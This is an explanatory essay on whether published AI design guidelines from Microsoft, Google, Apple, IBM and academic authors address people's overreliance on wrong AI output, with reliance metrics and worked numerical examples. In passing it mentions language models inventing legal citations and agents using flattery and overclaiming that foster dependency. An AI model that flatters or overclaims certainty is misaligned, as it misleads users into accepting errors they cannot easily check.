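# Whether usability-oriented AI design guidelines address overreliance

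## Usability, overreliance and how each is measured

Technology companies publish guidelines for designing products that use artificial intelligence (AI), most of which grew out of usability, the craft of making software effective, efficient and satisfying to use. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or incomplete. Both are relevant to any product that people find easy to use and that sometimes makes mistakes.

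Suppose a manager asks an office assistant that runs on a language model to summarise a forty-page report. The summary arrives in seconds and is fluent and well organised, but it gives the yearly growth in costs as 4% where the report has 14%. The manager doesn't notice the error and forwards the summary to the colleague who sets next year's budget. By the usual signs the product did well, since she quickly got what she asked for and would probably rate the assistant highly. To catch the error, she would have had to open the report and find the right table. Much of her reason for using the assistant was to avoid this verification cost, which is the time and effort of checking whether an output is right.

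Real cases look similar. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers did not know the cases were fake, and Ibrahim and colleagues treat this as typical, in that people who overrely seldom mean to hand over responsibility.

An assistant designed according to the published guidelines might have helped the manager catch the figure, or it might have made the figure even easier to forward. Judging which is more likely requires knowing what the guidelines are for, what usability covers, and how to count a failure like hers.

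### Guideline sets and heuristic evaluation

A guideline set is a published list of design recommendations for products that contain AI. Large technology companies write many of these sets, drawing on research and their own products. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) distilled Microsoft's 18 guidelines from more than 150 recommendations in academic and industry sources. On its web page of the same name, Microsoft advises product teams to decide together which guidelines to prioritise, so a team can follow the set and still leave parts of it out.

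Google's counterpart is the *People + AI Guidebook*. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) found that practitioners use it to address design problems, teach, communicate with colleagues in other roles and develop in-house resources. Omissions from a guideline set can therefore affect much more than the design of a single interface.

Evaluators can check a product against such a list by heuristic evaluation, in which a few people inspect the interface for violations of the guidelines. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, tried the method on a printed dialogue from a telephone banking system. A customer who wanted to move $1,000 between accounts had to enter the sum in cents, and learned only at the end that they had no access to transfers. Nielsen counted sixteen usability problems in this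 exchange. A single usability specialist found 41% of them on average and a novice 22%, but three to five specialists together found between 74% and 87%.

The method is inexpensive, partly because it requires no users. An evaluator can report that the office assistant doesn't indicate how often it errs, but only a study with users can establish whether adding that information leads people to accept fewer wrong figures. Nielsen also found that evaluators had more trouble applying the heuristics about user errors than most of the others.

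### What usability includes

The standard definition of usability comes from Part 11 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and usually cited as ISO 9241-11. It defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular context of use. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", where resources include time, effort, money and materials. Satisfaction is the extent to which a person's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the product meet that person's needs and expectations.

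Usability and judgment are compatible under this definition. Effectiveness includes accuracy, so if the manager's goal was a correct summary for the budget, her session was less effective than it looked. ISO also notes that usability is broader than ease of use and is relevant to minimising the risk and consequences of use errors. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect, and the user may be unaware of the error. Forwarding an unchecked figure fits that description fairly well. The assistant's mistake probably does not, because ISO excludes system malfunctions.

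The result then depends on which goal the product team writes down. The manager's session succeeded if the goal was "produce a readable summary in under a minute", but failed if it was "pass on only figures that match the source". To discover that failure, someone on the team has to compare the figures with their sources, which is more work than timing a task or asking for a rating. A team could therefore follow the standard and still end up with good data on efficiency and satisfaction but little data on the part of effectiveness that concerns errors. ISO also lists avoidance of harm from use as a separate outcome from usability, so a team might regard the damaged budget as another team's responsibility.

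### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Reliance is what a person does with an AI output. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers on generative AI, sort the possibilities by whether the output is correct and whether the person accepts it:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
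| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and it doesn't always match how much they rely on it. An employee who thinks poorly of the assistant may still send its draft because the deadline is ten minutes away. Ibrahim and colleagues note that trust and reliance are not linearly related, since people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or explore what it can do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, likewise distinguish the attitude from the behaviour and argue that researchers should measure them separately.

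Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or other evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues list it as a cause of overreliance alongside complacency and cognitive offloading (letting a tool do one's thinking). They also list external causes, such as frictionless interfaces and employers who treat the system as an authority. The manager may not have shown automation bias, because she had no view of her own about cost growth for the assistant to override and never opened the report that contradicted the assistant. A remedy for automation bias might do little to help someone who is short of time.

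Friction is a deliberate delay, step or question that makes an action take more effort. For example, the assistant could ask the manager to open the source of each figure before she can forward the summary.

A cognitive forcing function adds friction meant to stop people from quickly accepting an AI's answer and to make them reason. For example, it may require them to make a decision before they see the answer. Passi and colleagues warn that these functions may lead to underreliance because they add mental work and can lower people's opinion of the output.

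### Three rates

Given a set of AI outputs and knowledge of which ones are correct, three fractions describe a person's reliance:

- Overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Underreliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs
- Acceptance rate = all outputs accepted ÷ all outputs

Overreliance and underreliance have different denominators, so they need not add up to a fixed total, and a design change can lower one while raising the other. Passi and colleagues instead use the complements, which are the percentage of correct outputs that people agree with and the percentage of incorrect outputs that they disagree with. In Raees and Papangelis's formulas for over- and underreliance, the denominator is the number of cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Percentages from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

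A product team can often get the acceptance rate from its logs. To measure the other two rates, it needs to know the correct answers. Experimenters choose tasks with known answers, but these are seldom available in ordinary office work.

Language models complicate measurement further, because much of their output is partly right. Suppose the manager's summary contained thirty statements, one of them false. If she throws the whole summary away, she avoids overreliance but also rejects twenty-nine correct statements. It makes more sense to measure reliance on such output statement by statement, though whoever compiles the answer key then has more to check.

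Passi and colleagues use Fok and Weld's distinction between grading the outcome and grading the strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is the better strategy. But on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, a grader who looks only at outcomes records an inappropriate acceptance. The three rates above are based on outcomes, so they measure how many wrong answers people accepted, which is what matters for the budget, but not whether people were foolish to accept them.

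### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a user works through 100 yes/no cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them. Rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. The user first works with a plain interface, then works through 100 comparable cases with one that adds friction.

| | Plain interface | With friction |
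|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 91% | 76% |
| Overreliance | 75% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 15% |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 80% |

Final accuracy is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected. It was 81 (76 + 5) in the plain interface and 80 (68 + 12) with friction. Friction cut overreliance almost by half because the user rejected seven more wrong answers, but accuracy fell slightly because the user also rejected eight more right ones.

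With friction, the user rejected the AI's output 24 times. The AI was wrong in 12 of those cases and right in the other 12, so the user's accuracy was 80%, the same as if they had accepted everything. Rejection raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the rejected cases.

Friction did, however, make the user better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the plain interface, the user accepted 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. With friction, the gap was 45 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separates the loss caused by relying too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to distinguish one situation from another. In the example, friction improved the user's discrimination but also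 made the user more reluctant to accept any answer, which offset the gain.

The acceptance rate alone would have revealed none of this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their final accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow. Likewise, the invented user's acceptance rate of 76% is compatible with a final accuracy of 96%, if the user rejects all 20 wrong answers and only 4 right ones, and with 56%, if all 24 rejected answers are right.

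Less overreliance, then, need not mean better decisions. How the trade turns out depends heavily on how good the AI is. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

final accuracy = *p* × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − overreliance).

Friction therefore raises accuracy only if overreliance falls by more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the rise in underreliance. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the factor is 4. Underreliance rose by 10 points in the example, so overreliance had to fall by more than 40 points, but it fell by only 35. If the AI were right 60% of the time, the factor would be 1.5, and the same changes in behaviour would raise final accuracy from 67% to 75%. At 95% the factor is 19, which makes friction very hard to justify by accuracy alone.

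Accuracy alone may still be the wrong test, because it weights all mistakes equally. In the example, the user accepts 15 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones with the plain interface, but accepts 8 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones with friction. If a wrong acceptance does twice the damage of a wrong rejection, friction does less total damage (28 against 34), not counting the time it takes.

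## What the published guidelines say about overreliance

The first step in judging whether a set of guidelines can protect people from overreliance is to see whether its writers name overreliance or automation bias, tell designers to inform users about errors, want users to check the output or decide for themselves, and recommend friction.

Six texts contain most of the relevant guidance. Two come from Microsoft, the 18 guidelines that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019 and the 2025 *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*. Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR) addresses overreliance in the *Explainability + Trust* chapter of its guidebook. Apple gives advice on machine learning in its Human Interface Guidelines, the design manual for people who build apps for its devices. IBM published *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* in 2024. *Design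 Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 principles for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. It comes from Carnegie Mellon University and is the only one of the six not produced by a technology company.

| Text | Names overreliance or automation bias | Informs users about errors | Has users check or decide | Recommends friction |
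|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amershi and colleagues, Microsoft, 2019 | No | Yes, including how often they occur | Only when the AI is unsure what the user wants | No |
| Google PAIR, 2021 edition | Yes, as "over-trusting" | Yes | Yes, when stakes are high or confidence is low | Only a prompt in those cases |
| Apple, 2019 with later updates | No section on it | Partly, under limitations and confidence | Lets people correct results and choose among options | No section on it |
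| *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, IBM, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's framework, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one possible measure |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, as over-trust and dependency | Yes, as limitations | Lets people step in and override | Only confirmation in some tasks |

The two texts that explicitly recommend friction date from 2024 and 2025, and both are about generative AI. Microsoft's 18 guidelines contain neither "overreliance" nor "automation bias", although the European Union's AI Act uses the second term. An evaluator using the 18 guidelines as a checklist for the office assistant would have none to cite against the button that lets the manager forward an unchecked figure with one click.

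### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Amershi and colleagues call their list "AI usability guidelines" and group the guidelines by when they apply: at first contact, during interaction, when the AI is wrong, and over time. To judge whether the list addresses overreliance, it helps to sort the guidelines instead by how each is likely to affect a person who has not noticed that an output is wrong.

| Likely effect | Guidelines |
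|---|---|
| Informs the user | G1 Make clear what the system can do; G2 Make clear how well the system can do what it can do; G10 Scope services when in doubt; G11 Make clear why the system did what it did |
| Helps once the user has noticed an error | G8 Support efficient dismissal; G9 Support efficient correction |
| Reduces effort | G3 Time services based on context; G4 Show contextually relevant information; G7 Support efficient invocation; G12 Remember recent interactions; G13 Learn from user behavior |
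| Serves other purposes | G5 and G6 on social norms and bias; G14 to G18 on updates, feedback and settings |

Any protection for that person has to come mainly from the guidelines about informing users. G2 comes closest to addressing the manager's problem, since it asks designers to "help the user understand how often the AI system may make mistakes". If she had known that one summary in ten contained a wrong figure, she would have had a reason to open the report. She still would not have known which figure to look up, because an error rate describes the system in general and she had to decide about a particular number.

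Designers can also satisfy G2 without giving an error rate. One practitioner who tested a music recommender for Amershi and colleagues rated the phrase "we think you'll like" as a clear application of it. The phrase signals that the recommendation is a guess, but a listener can't tell from it how often such guesses are right. G2 is also easy to confuse with G1. Five of the eleven experts who reviewed the team's reworded versions of both still found them hard to tell apart. A designer who confuses the two may explain what a product does and think that this also covers its errors.

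G11 has a similar weakness. One participant counted the words "Fastest Route" under a navigation app's suggested route as an explanation of why the app chose it. The words show which criterion the app used, which is useful to a driver who would rather avoid the motorway, but they give no evidence that the route is the fastest. Similarly, a note under the manager's summary might read "includes the main cost figures", which would be true but wouldn't help the manager catch the 4%.

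G8 and G9 help only after someone has noticed the mistake. With an easy way to edit the summary, the manager could have changed 4% to 14% in seconds, but only if she had known the figure was wrong. However, G9 can occasionally help people notice mistakes too. One search engine that a participant tested displayed a notice above the results when it corrected people's spelling, so they could see the correction and restore the original query with one click.

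The guidelines that reduce effort help people get an output faster. Under G7 people can call up the AI easily, and under G12 they don't have to repeat what they just told it. These are ordinary conveniences, and sorting them by likely effect is only a first guess. A designer could apply G4 by placing the relevant table from a report beside the AI's summary of it, which would make the summary easier to check. The examples participants gave for G4 were different, such as local show times after a film search or accessories beside a games console.

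In the same study, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 practitioners of human-computer interaction to look for applications and violations of the guidelines in 20 popular products. After removing duplicates and misreadings, they had 313 applications and 277 violations. Products widely followed G1, G4 and G12, among others. Violations clearly outnumbered applications for G2, G11 and G17 (the guideline on global settings). One participant complained that a navigation app didn't indicate how accurate its arrival times were, and another that an app called its route the "best route" without giving the criteria.

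Popular products in 2019 did well on relevance and memory, but badly on disclosing error rates and giving explanations. The counts are rough because participants were collecting examples and did not audit each product completely. Still, they suggest that omissions from the list are only part of the problem, since a team can also neglect the guidelines about errors that the list includes.

### How Microsoft arrived at the 18

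The team started with 168 candidate guidelines, gathered from products and guidelines inside and outside Microsoft, from public articles and from scholarly papers. Three team members grouped these into 35 concepts. The team then cut the list to 20 by removing concepts it considered too vague to design for, too specific to one kind of AI, or not specific to AI at all.

Amershi and colleagues removed "Build trust" at this stage because it was too vague. They explain that they preferred specific, observable guidelines which were "likely to contribute to building trust". Trust therefore remained an aim, and the removal was not a precaution against people trusting a product too much. The final list has no guideline on what to do when that happens. The team worried instead about too little trust, writing that unpredictable behaviour can erode users' confidence and lead them to abandon AI technology.

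Next, eleven team members each spent an hour looking for applications and violations of the 20 guidelines in AI products or features of their choice, 13 in total. They found few applications of the guidelines "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate". The team decided that both were instances of G10 and removed them as separate guidelines.

For overreliance, this merger was a greater loss than the removal of "build trust". A product that informs people when to take control alerts them that they now need to use their own judgment, and the manager got no such alert. The final G10 is narrower. Its description has the system ask for clarification or reduce its service when it is "uncertain about a user's goals". The manager's goal was clear, since she wanted a summary. A designer who followed this description would have no reason to interrupt her, even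 if the model had assigned a low probability to the 4%.

The scarcity of applications is also weak evidence against a guideline. If few products tell users when to take over, evaluators will find few examples of it, whether or not people would benefit from it. The evaluators also looked for violations, which should correct for this, but people find it hard to report something that is missing. In the later study with practitioners, participants marked a guideline as "does not apply" 73 times only because they could find no example of it, and another 20 times when the product violated it. Amershi and colleagues removed or reclassified these cases.

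The team also required each guideline to be a short rule of action that starts with a verb and has no conjunctions, so that an evaluator could decide clearly whether an interface followed it. As a result, they split "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" into G7, G8 and G9. The number of guidelines on a theme is therefore a poor measure of how much the team cared about it.

The team left out advice about the underlying model because an evaluator had to be able to observe each guideline in an interface. Eric Horvitz, a co-author of the 18 guidelines, had written in 1999 that a system should weigh drawbacks, benefits and uncertainties when choosing an action, but this principle was omitted for that reason. An assistant following it would weigh the harm of a wrong budget figure against the bother of asking the manager to check. Donald Norman in 1994 and Kristina Höök in 2000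 had also recommended safeguards, such as verification steps, to prevent intelligent systems from taking unwanted actions. Amershi and colleagues cite all three, but none of the 18 guidelines recommends a verification step.

The choice of products pointed in the same direction. For the study with practitioners, the team started from rankings of the most popular apps, software and websites in the United States. It ended with two products in each of ten categories:

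- online shopping, web search, email and social networks
- navigation, music recommendation, activity tracking and photo albums
- autocomplete and voice assistants

A wrong song or a badly sorted photo does little harm, and the user usually notices it at once. In such products, it makes sense to let users easily dismiss or correct errors, and a confirmation step before each song would be absurd. Amershi and colleagues acknowledged that high-risk or highly regulated areas, such as semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems, might require specialised guidelines. An assistant that summarises reports for a budget fits neither group. It looks like an everyday convenience, but its mistakes can be expensive and hard to see.

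### Google on calibrated trust

In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared the first versions of the guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple, all published in May and June 2019. They sorted 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 113 from Google and 59 from Apple into twelve categories, including privacy, fairness, training data, errors, explainability, confidence, and users' expectations. The errors category, with 26 guidelines, covered what designers should do before and after the AI makes a mistake. No category was devoted to overreliance, where a person accepts the AI's mistakes.

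Guidelines without a category for overreliance may still include advice on it under other headings. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook*, published on 8 May 2019 and updated in May 2021, is the best example. In *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, an online course on the second edition, Google names "properly calibrated user trust" as one of its two points of focus. Calibrated trust matches what the system can and cannot do.

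In its chapter on trust, Google PAIR writes that "the user shouldn't trust the system completely" and should know when to apply their own judgement. The chapter mentions research on people who are needlessly suspicious of software and on people "over-trusting an AI system to do something that it can't". Of the company texts from before the spread of chatbots, only this one treats excessive trust as a separate design problem.

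Its advice is also more concrete than Microsoft's. A daily commuter may not need a navigation app to explain its arrival time, but someone catching a flight may need to cross-check it, so the app should point out that it refreshes traffic data only once an hour. A running app should tell people that its route recommendations include no data on street lighting, rather than just telling them to be careful in the evening. In both examples, the user learns about a specific gap when it matters and can act on it. Similarly, the assistant could tell the manager that it often misreads figures in tables.

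Google PAIR is cautious about showing users how certain a model is. A misleadingly high figure "may cause users to blindly accept a result", and people may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. The team therefore suggests testing such displays and omitting them where they don't affect decisions. It also suggests showing a short list of possible answers instead, which can prompt people to rely on their own judgement. For example, a plant app might show poison oak, maple and blackberry so that a hiker could compare the leaves. This method is harder to apply to a forty-page summary because almost any statement in it could have alternatives.

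The chapter ends by advising designers to prompt users to check the output when confidence is low or stakes are high. This is mild friction, though PAIR doesn't call it that. The chapter does not suggest making people decide before they see the AI's answer.

Other advice in the chapter encourages designers to establish trust, grow it, maintain it and regain it after errors. To establish trust, they should highlight what is familiar and refer to third-party sources that users already believe. Both measures can raise trust without showing users how accurate the product is. To maintain trust, designers should "automate more when trust is high, or risk of error is low". Low risk is a sound reason to automate more, but high trust can be misplaced. If the manager trusts the assistant more than it deserves, following this advice could remove the step at which she might have caught the 4%.

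PAIR's suggested user research questions have the same slant. They include "what, if anything, would increase your trust in this recommendation?" and a question about satisfaction with the explanation. None is about whether the participant accepted a wrong recommendation.

PAIR also makes a commercial case for honesty. If a product indicates that a prediction may be wrong, users may trust that prediction less, but they may rely on the product more in the long run because they are less likely to over-trust it and be disappointed. This argument depends on users discovering their mistakes, since a user who never learns that a prediction was wrong won't be disappointed by it.

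Google has since reorganised the guidebook. Design Principles FTW, a website that collects design principles, gives PAIR's first principle as "Design for the appropriate level of user autonomy" in *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), a list dated 8 August 2025. The accompanying text says that people expect tools to make them more efficient but also prefer to stay in control. It says designers should know when a user is willing to delegate a task and "when to leave control with the user entirely". This supports human decision-making, but willingness to delegate is a preference, which the manager fully had.

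### Apple and IBM

Apple's guidance treats errors mainly as something to repair. A 2024 version calls mistakes inevitable and warns that they can damage users' experience and "decrease their trust in your app". It advises developers to anticipate mistakes, help people handle them, and learn from them when doing so improves the app. The harms it warns of occur when people notice an error, not when they accept one without realizing it.

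Apple's *Corrections*, another page from the same year, describes a photo app that automatically crops a picture in a way the person dislikes. Anyone can see a bad crop, so an easy way to undo it solves the problem. An undo button would not have helped the manager, because her wrong figure looked exactly like a correct one.

Wright and colleagues found that Apple gave more weight than the others to categories that make for a smooth experience, such as error prevention, confidence and multiple options. Only Apple had guidelines on calibration, meaning the adjustment of a model to a new user. Two of these were to avoid asking people to take part more than once and to let them cancel at any time. These rules are considerate in a set-up process, but they also reflect a general reluctance to interrupt. Wright and colleagues attributed Apple's emphasis to the company's culture of "seamless user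 experience".

Apple also covered confidence and limitations. The confidence category in the comparison includes advice to avoid showing results when confidence is low, which can prevent overreliance because users can't accept an answer they never see. This works only if the model's confidence predicts its errors well. Apple's guidance from before the chatbots is still in use. In a September 2026 version of *Generative models and machine learning*, Apple tells developers to "keep the intended experience in mind" when adding generative models, and refers them to the machine-learning pages for best practices.

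IBM went further in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, which its researchers presented in May 2024 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The paper distinguishes general heuristics, such as those of Nielsen and Molich, from guidelines for a particular technology, and offers six principles for generative AI. One is to design for appropriate trust and reliance. Its strategies include using friction against overreliance, by slowing people down at important decisions so that they review the output critically. Another principle is to design for imperfect output, which includes making the model's uncertainty visible.

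Microsoft's 18 guidelines lack this advice. Its presence in a company's published guidelines shows that such guidelines can include friction. But the strategy is only one line long, so designers still have to make the difficult choices about which decisions are important and how much delay each one justifies.

In *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, a review of standards and company guidelines, Zhao and Xu (2025) warn of "automation complacency, where users blindly trust the system". In their principle on usability, they also recommend that people reach their goals "with minimal effort". To address over-reliance, they suggest communicating the system's limitations so that people form realistic expectations. They do not discuss whether the effort that designers remove might include the effort of checking.

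### Microsoft's overreliance framework

Microsoft returned to the problem directly in 2025, when Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues published a technical report with a framework for product teams. The web version opens by calling overreliance "one of the main barriers to user success". Microsoft lists consequences including costly mistakes, severe harm, lost productivity, lost trust and people abandoning the product. This is a usability argument, because it treats overreliance as a product's failure to serve its users. Microsoft also says the usual cause is design that "makes it difficult to spot errors", rather than careless users.

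The framework covers content the AI takes from a reliable source, such as a database or web search results. The manager's summary falls within its scope because the correct figure was in the report. A team first estimates the risk by asking what mistakes the AI makes, what harm follows when people accept them, and who the users are. Microsoft notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, and that risk is higher among people who know little about AI or the task, or who trust AI strongly in general. It suggests imagining the newspaper headline that would follow a failure, such as one about a company losing millions after relying on faulty data.

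The team then works towards three goals for the user experience (UX):

1. Create realistic mental models. Users should understand what the system can do, what mistakes it makes and how often, and roughly how it works.
2. Signal to users when to verify. The design should make mistakes easy to spot.
3. Facilitate verification. Checking an output should take less mental effort.

In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived these goals from barriers they had observed in several studies. Mihaela Vorvoreanu, who also co-authored the 18 guidelines, described the barriers in a talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*. According to the talk, most people, including advanced users, think of generative AI as a kind of web search. It also reported that people are not inclined to verify its outputs, and that those who try find it difficult.

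Vorvoreanu criticised common remedies. Many products carry a notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect, which she called the "warning sticker strategy". Users seem to have learned that content may be wrong, but such notices don't mention that it may be incomplete, so people may not realise that something important is missing. She also suggested that citations may discourage people from checking, because they resemble the references in a research paper and so look rigorous.

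In the framework, Microsoft links three of the 18 older guidelines (G1, G2 and G11) to the first of the new goals, and none to the second or third. Cognitive forcing functions, such as friction, time to think, confirmation dialogues, and critiques or questions from an AI, appear under the second goal and have no guideline number. A team that works only from the 18 guidelines therefore has support for helping people understand the system, but has to look elsewhere for ways to make them check a particular output.

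Of the two goals without a guideline, the third, facilitating verification, is easier to reconcile with usability because it makes checking less laborious. If the assistant had linked each figure to its place in the report, the manager could have compared them in a few seconds. Forcing functions deliberately add effort, so a designer who has learned to remove steps needs a special reason to add one. The framework includes both approaches and leaves teams to choose between them.

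Microsoft warns that "many overreliance mitigations can backfire". Explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and the mere presence of sources can make people trust an output more. This affects G11, one of the three guidelines that Microsoft recommends for reducing overreliance. The framework uses G11 to teach people how the system works in general, for example that it generates text rather than simply retrieving it. In the original list, G11 meant explaining why the system did what it did, so a team following that version may add an explanation to each output. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could then increase overreliance, even though an evaluator would record G11 as satisfied.

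Microsoft therefore regards evidence from user research as indispensable. It names mostly familiar methods, including usability testing, heuristic evaluation and cognitive walkthroughs, in which an evaluator goes through a task step by step as a user would. To test verification aids, it proposes measuring task accuracy, time on task and satisfaction. Accuracy is the valuable addition, but it can stay almost level while overreliance falls sharply, as in the invented example with 100 cases. A team that looked only at accuracy and time would then conclude that friction only slowed people down.

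### Principles for AI agents

Agents make the problem harder because a wrong output may be an action the system has already taken. According to Microsoft's framework, the risk of overreliance is higher when the AI can act without giving the user a chance to review. If the office assistant could send messages by itself, it might forward the 4% figure before the manager had seen it.

Zhu and colleagues wrote their principles with such systems in mind. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery in April 2026, found 216 records from 2019 onwards and kept 106 papers after screening. From these they derived 15 candidate principles and removed one that concerned the design process. They started from 2019 because they assumed Amershi and colleagues had covered earlier work, and they adopted the same four stages of interaction.

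Under the first principle, designers should brief people on an agent's purpose, capabilities and limitations before first use, "avoiding both over-trust and under-trust". The 2019 guidelines on expectations contain no such phrase. Another principle is to negotiate shared control, so that people can always intervene in an agent's actions or override them. This restores some of what Microsoft lost when it merged the guideline on taking control into G10. But being able to intervene is different from being prompted to, as with the manager, who could have opened the report at any time.

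Some of the other principles keep the older priorities. On transparency, Zhu and colleagues advise that too much explanation "reduces efficiency" and too little "erodes trust", but this advice doesn't address the possibility that an explanation leads people to accept something false. They also tell designers to minimize non-urgent interruptions because users tolerate them badly. A request to check a figure is an interruption, and it may seem least urgent when the user doesn't suspect an error. However, they answer the objection that human control makes agents less efficient by arguing that, in high-stakes or ambiguous tasks, agents are useful partly because they can ask for confirmation and support correction.

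In their principle on consistency, Zhu and colleagues advise designers to put consistent behaviour before accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable mistakes but not to random ones. They cite an experiment by Daronnat and colleagues in which people couldn't build a working understanding of an agent whose errors were random, so their performance stayed poor. If an assistant always misread figures in footnotes, the manager could learn to check footnotes. Language models' errors may not be that regular, and much of the research behind the principles concerns older, scripted agents. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the difference but expect the findings to hold, arguing that they describe the relationship between people and agents rather than a particular technology.

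The principle that sounds most like a rule against overreliance is to "actively prevent unhealthy dependency". Under it, designers should remove nonessential features that foster dependency, such as flattery, overclaiming and unclear boundaries, and should preserve people's autonomy and competence. Such dependency overlaps only partly with overreliance. A lonely person may depend on a companion chatbot that makes no factual errors, and someone who uses an assistant once a year may accept a wrong figure from it. The two overlap most clearly in overclaiming, because people have less reason to check a guess when a system presents it as certain.

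Three expert evaluators applied the principles to nine agents, first as new users and then as returning ones, on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). The principle on dependency had the lowest average, −1.22. ChatGPT had the highest average across principles, +1.14, and the companion service Character.ai had the lowest, −0.36. The ratings reflect the evaluators' judgment of how well the agents' features match the principles, and don't measure how many wrong outputs users accepted. Zhu and colleagues propose also checking for "instances of inappropriate user reliance" in future evaluations.

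## The argument that usability guidelines favour acceptance

Some critics think that the guidelines have gaps and also that following them well could increase overreliance, because a product designed for ease makes wrong output easier to accept. Podesta, a designer at IBM, argues in *Rethinking Cognitive Friction* (2024) that design practice still depends on principles of productivity, efficiency and cognitive ease that are "fundamentally at odds" with some of today's priorities. Her main example is overreliance on AI.

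The claim that usability guidelines omit overreliance is easy to confuse with the claim that following them raises the share of wrong outputs people accept. Reading the guidelines is enough to check the first claim, but checking the second also requires evidence of how people behave.

### From saved effort to wrong answers

The argument for the causal claim has four steps:

1. People save mental effort when they can.
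2. Usability guidelines remove effort from calling up the AI, reading its output and accepting it.
3. Fluent output gives people no cue to check.
4. Wrong output therefore passes as easily as correct output.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the brain as a "cognitive miser" that evolved to conserve energy. Saving effort was also why the manager with the forty-page report used an assistant.

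Several of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, such as G7 on easy invocation and G12 on memory, remove effort before the user reaches the point of accepting an output. But none of the 18 is about making output easy to accept, and G8 and G9 are about making it easy to dismiss and correct. As written, the list doesn't favour accepting over rejecting. In practice, though, rejecting takes more effort, because the user needs a reason to do it. A manager given a figure of 4%, for example, can accept it without opening the report, but has to open it to find a reason to reject the figure.

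There is some evidence that people think less about text they obtain easily. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 participants write short paragraphs under several conditions, including alone and with an ordinary chatbot, and later try to reproduce them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average recall was 0.88 for paragraphs written alone and 0.38 for those written with the chatbot. The study doesn't show that people accept errors in such text, because the topics required no factual knowledge and Chen and Gero didn't measure acceptance of errors.

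The step about fluency assumes that people confuse how smoothly a text reads with how accurate it is, a confusion Xu and colleagues consider common. A colleague who is unsure of a figure might leave a gap or add a question mark, but the assistant's wrong figure appeared in the same tidy sentence as the right ones. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, similarly argue that polished output looks like a finished product to consume. One of the six designers they studied copied the AI's ideas word for word, but the task was to generate ideas, so there was no wrong answer to catch.

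Xu and colleagues also propose a mathematical version of the argument, using a drift diffusion model. In such a model, a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, here "reject" at 0 and "accept" at 1. The starting point *z* is the person's initial leaning, and the drift *v* is the direction and strength of the evidence. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who are used to fluent output start close to "accept", so they need very little evidence to get there. With the noise set to 1, the standard formula is

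probability of accepting = (1 − e^(−2*vz*)) / (1 − e^(−2*v*)).

Suppose *v* is −1 for a wrong output and +1 for a correct one. These numbers are invented, but they show what moving the starting point does:

| | Neutral start (*z* = 0.5) | Start near "accept" (*z* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 27% | 62% |
| Underreliance | 27% | 8% |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 73% | 65% |
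| Final accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 73% | 81% |

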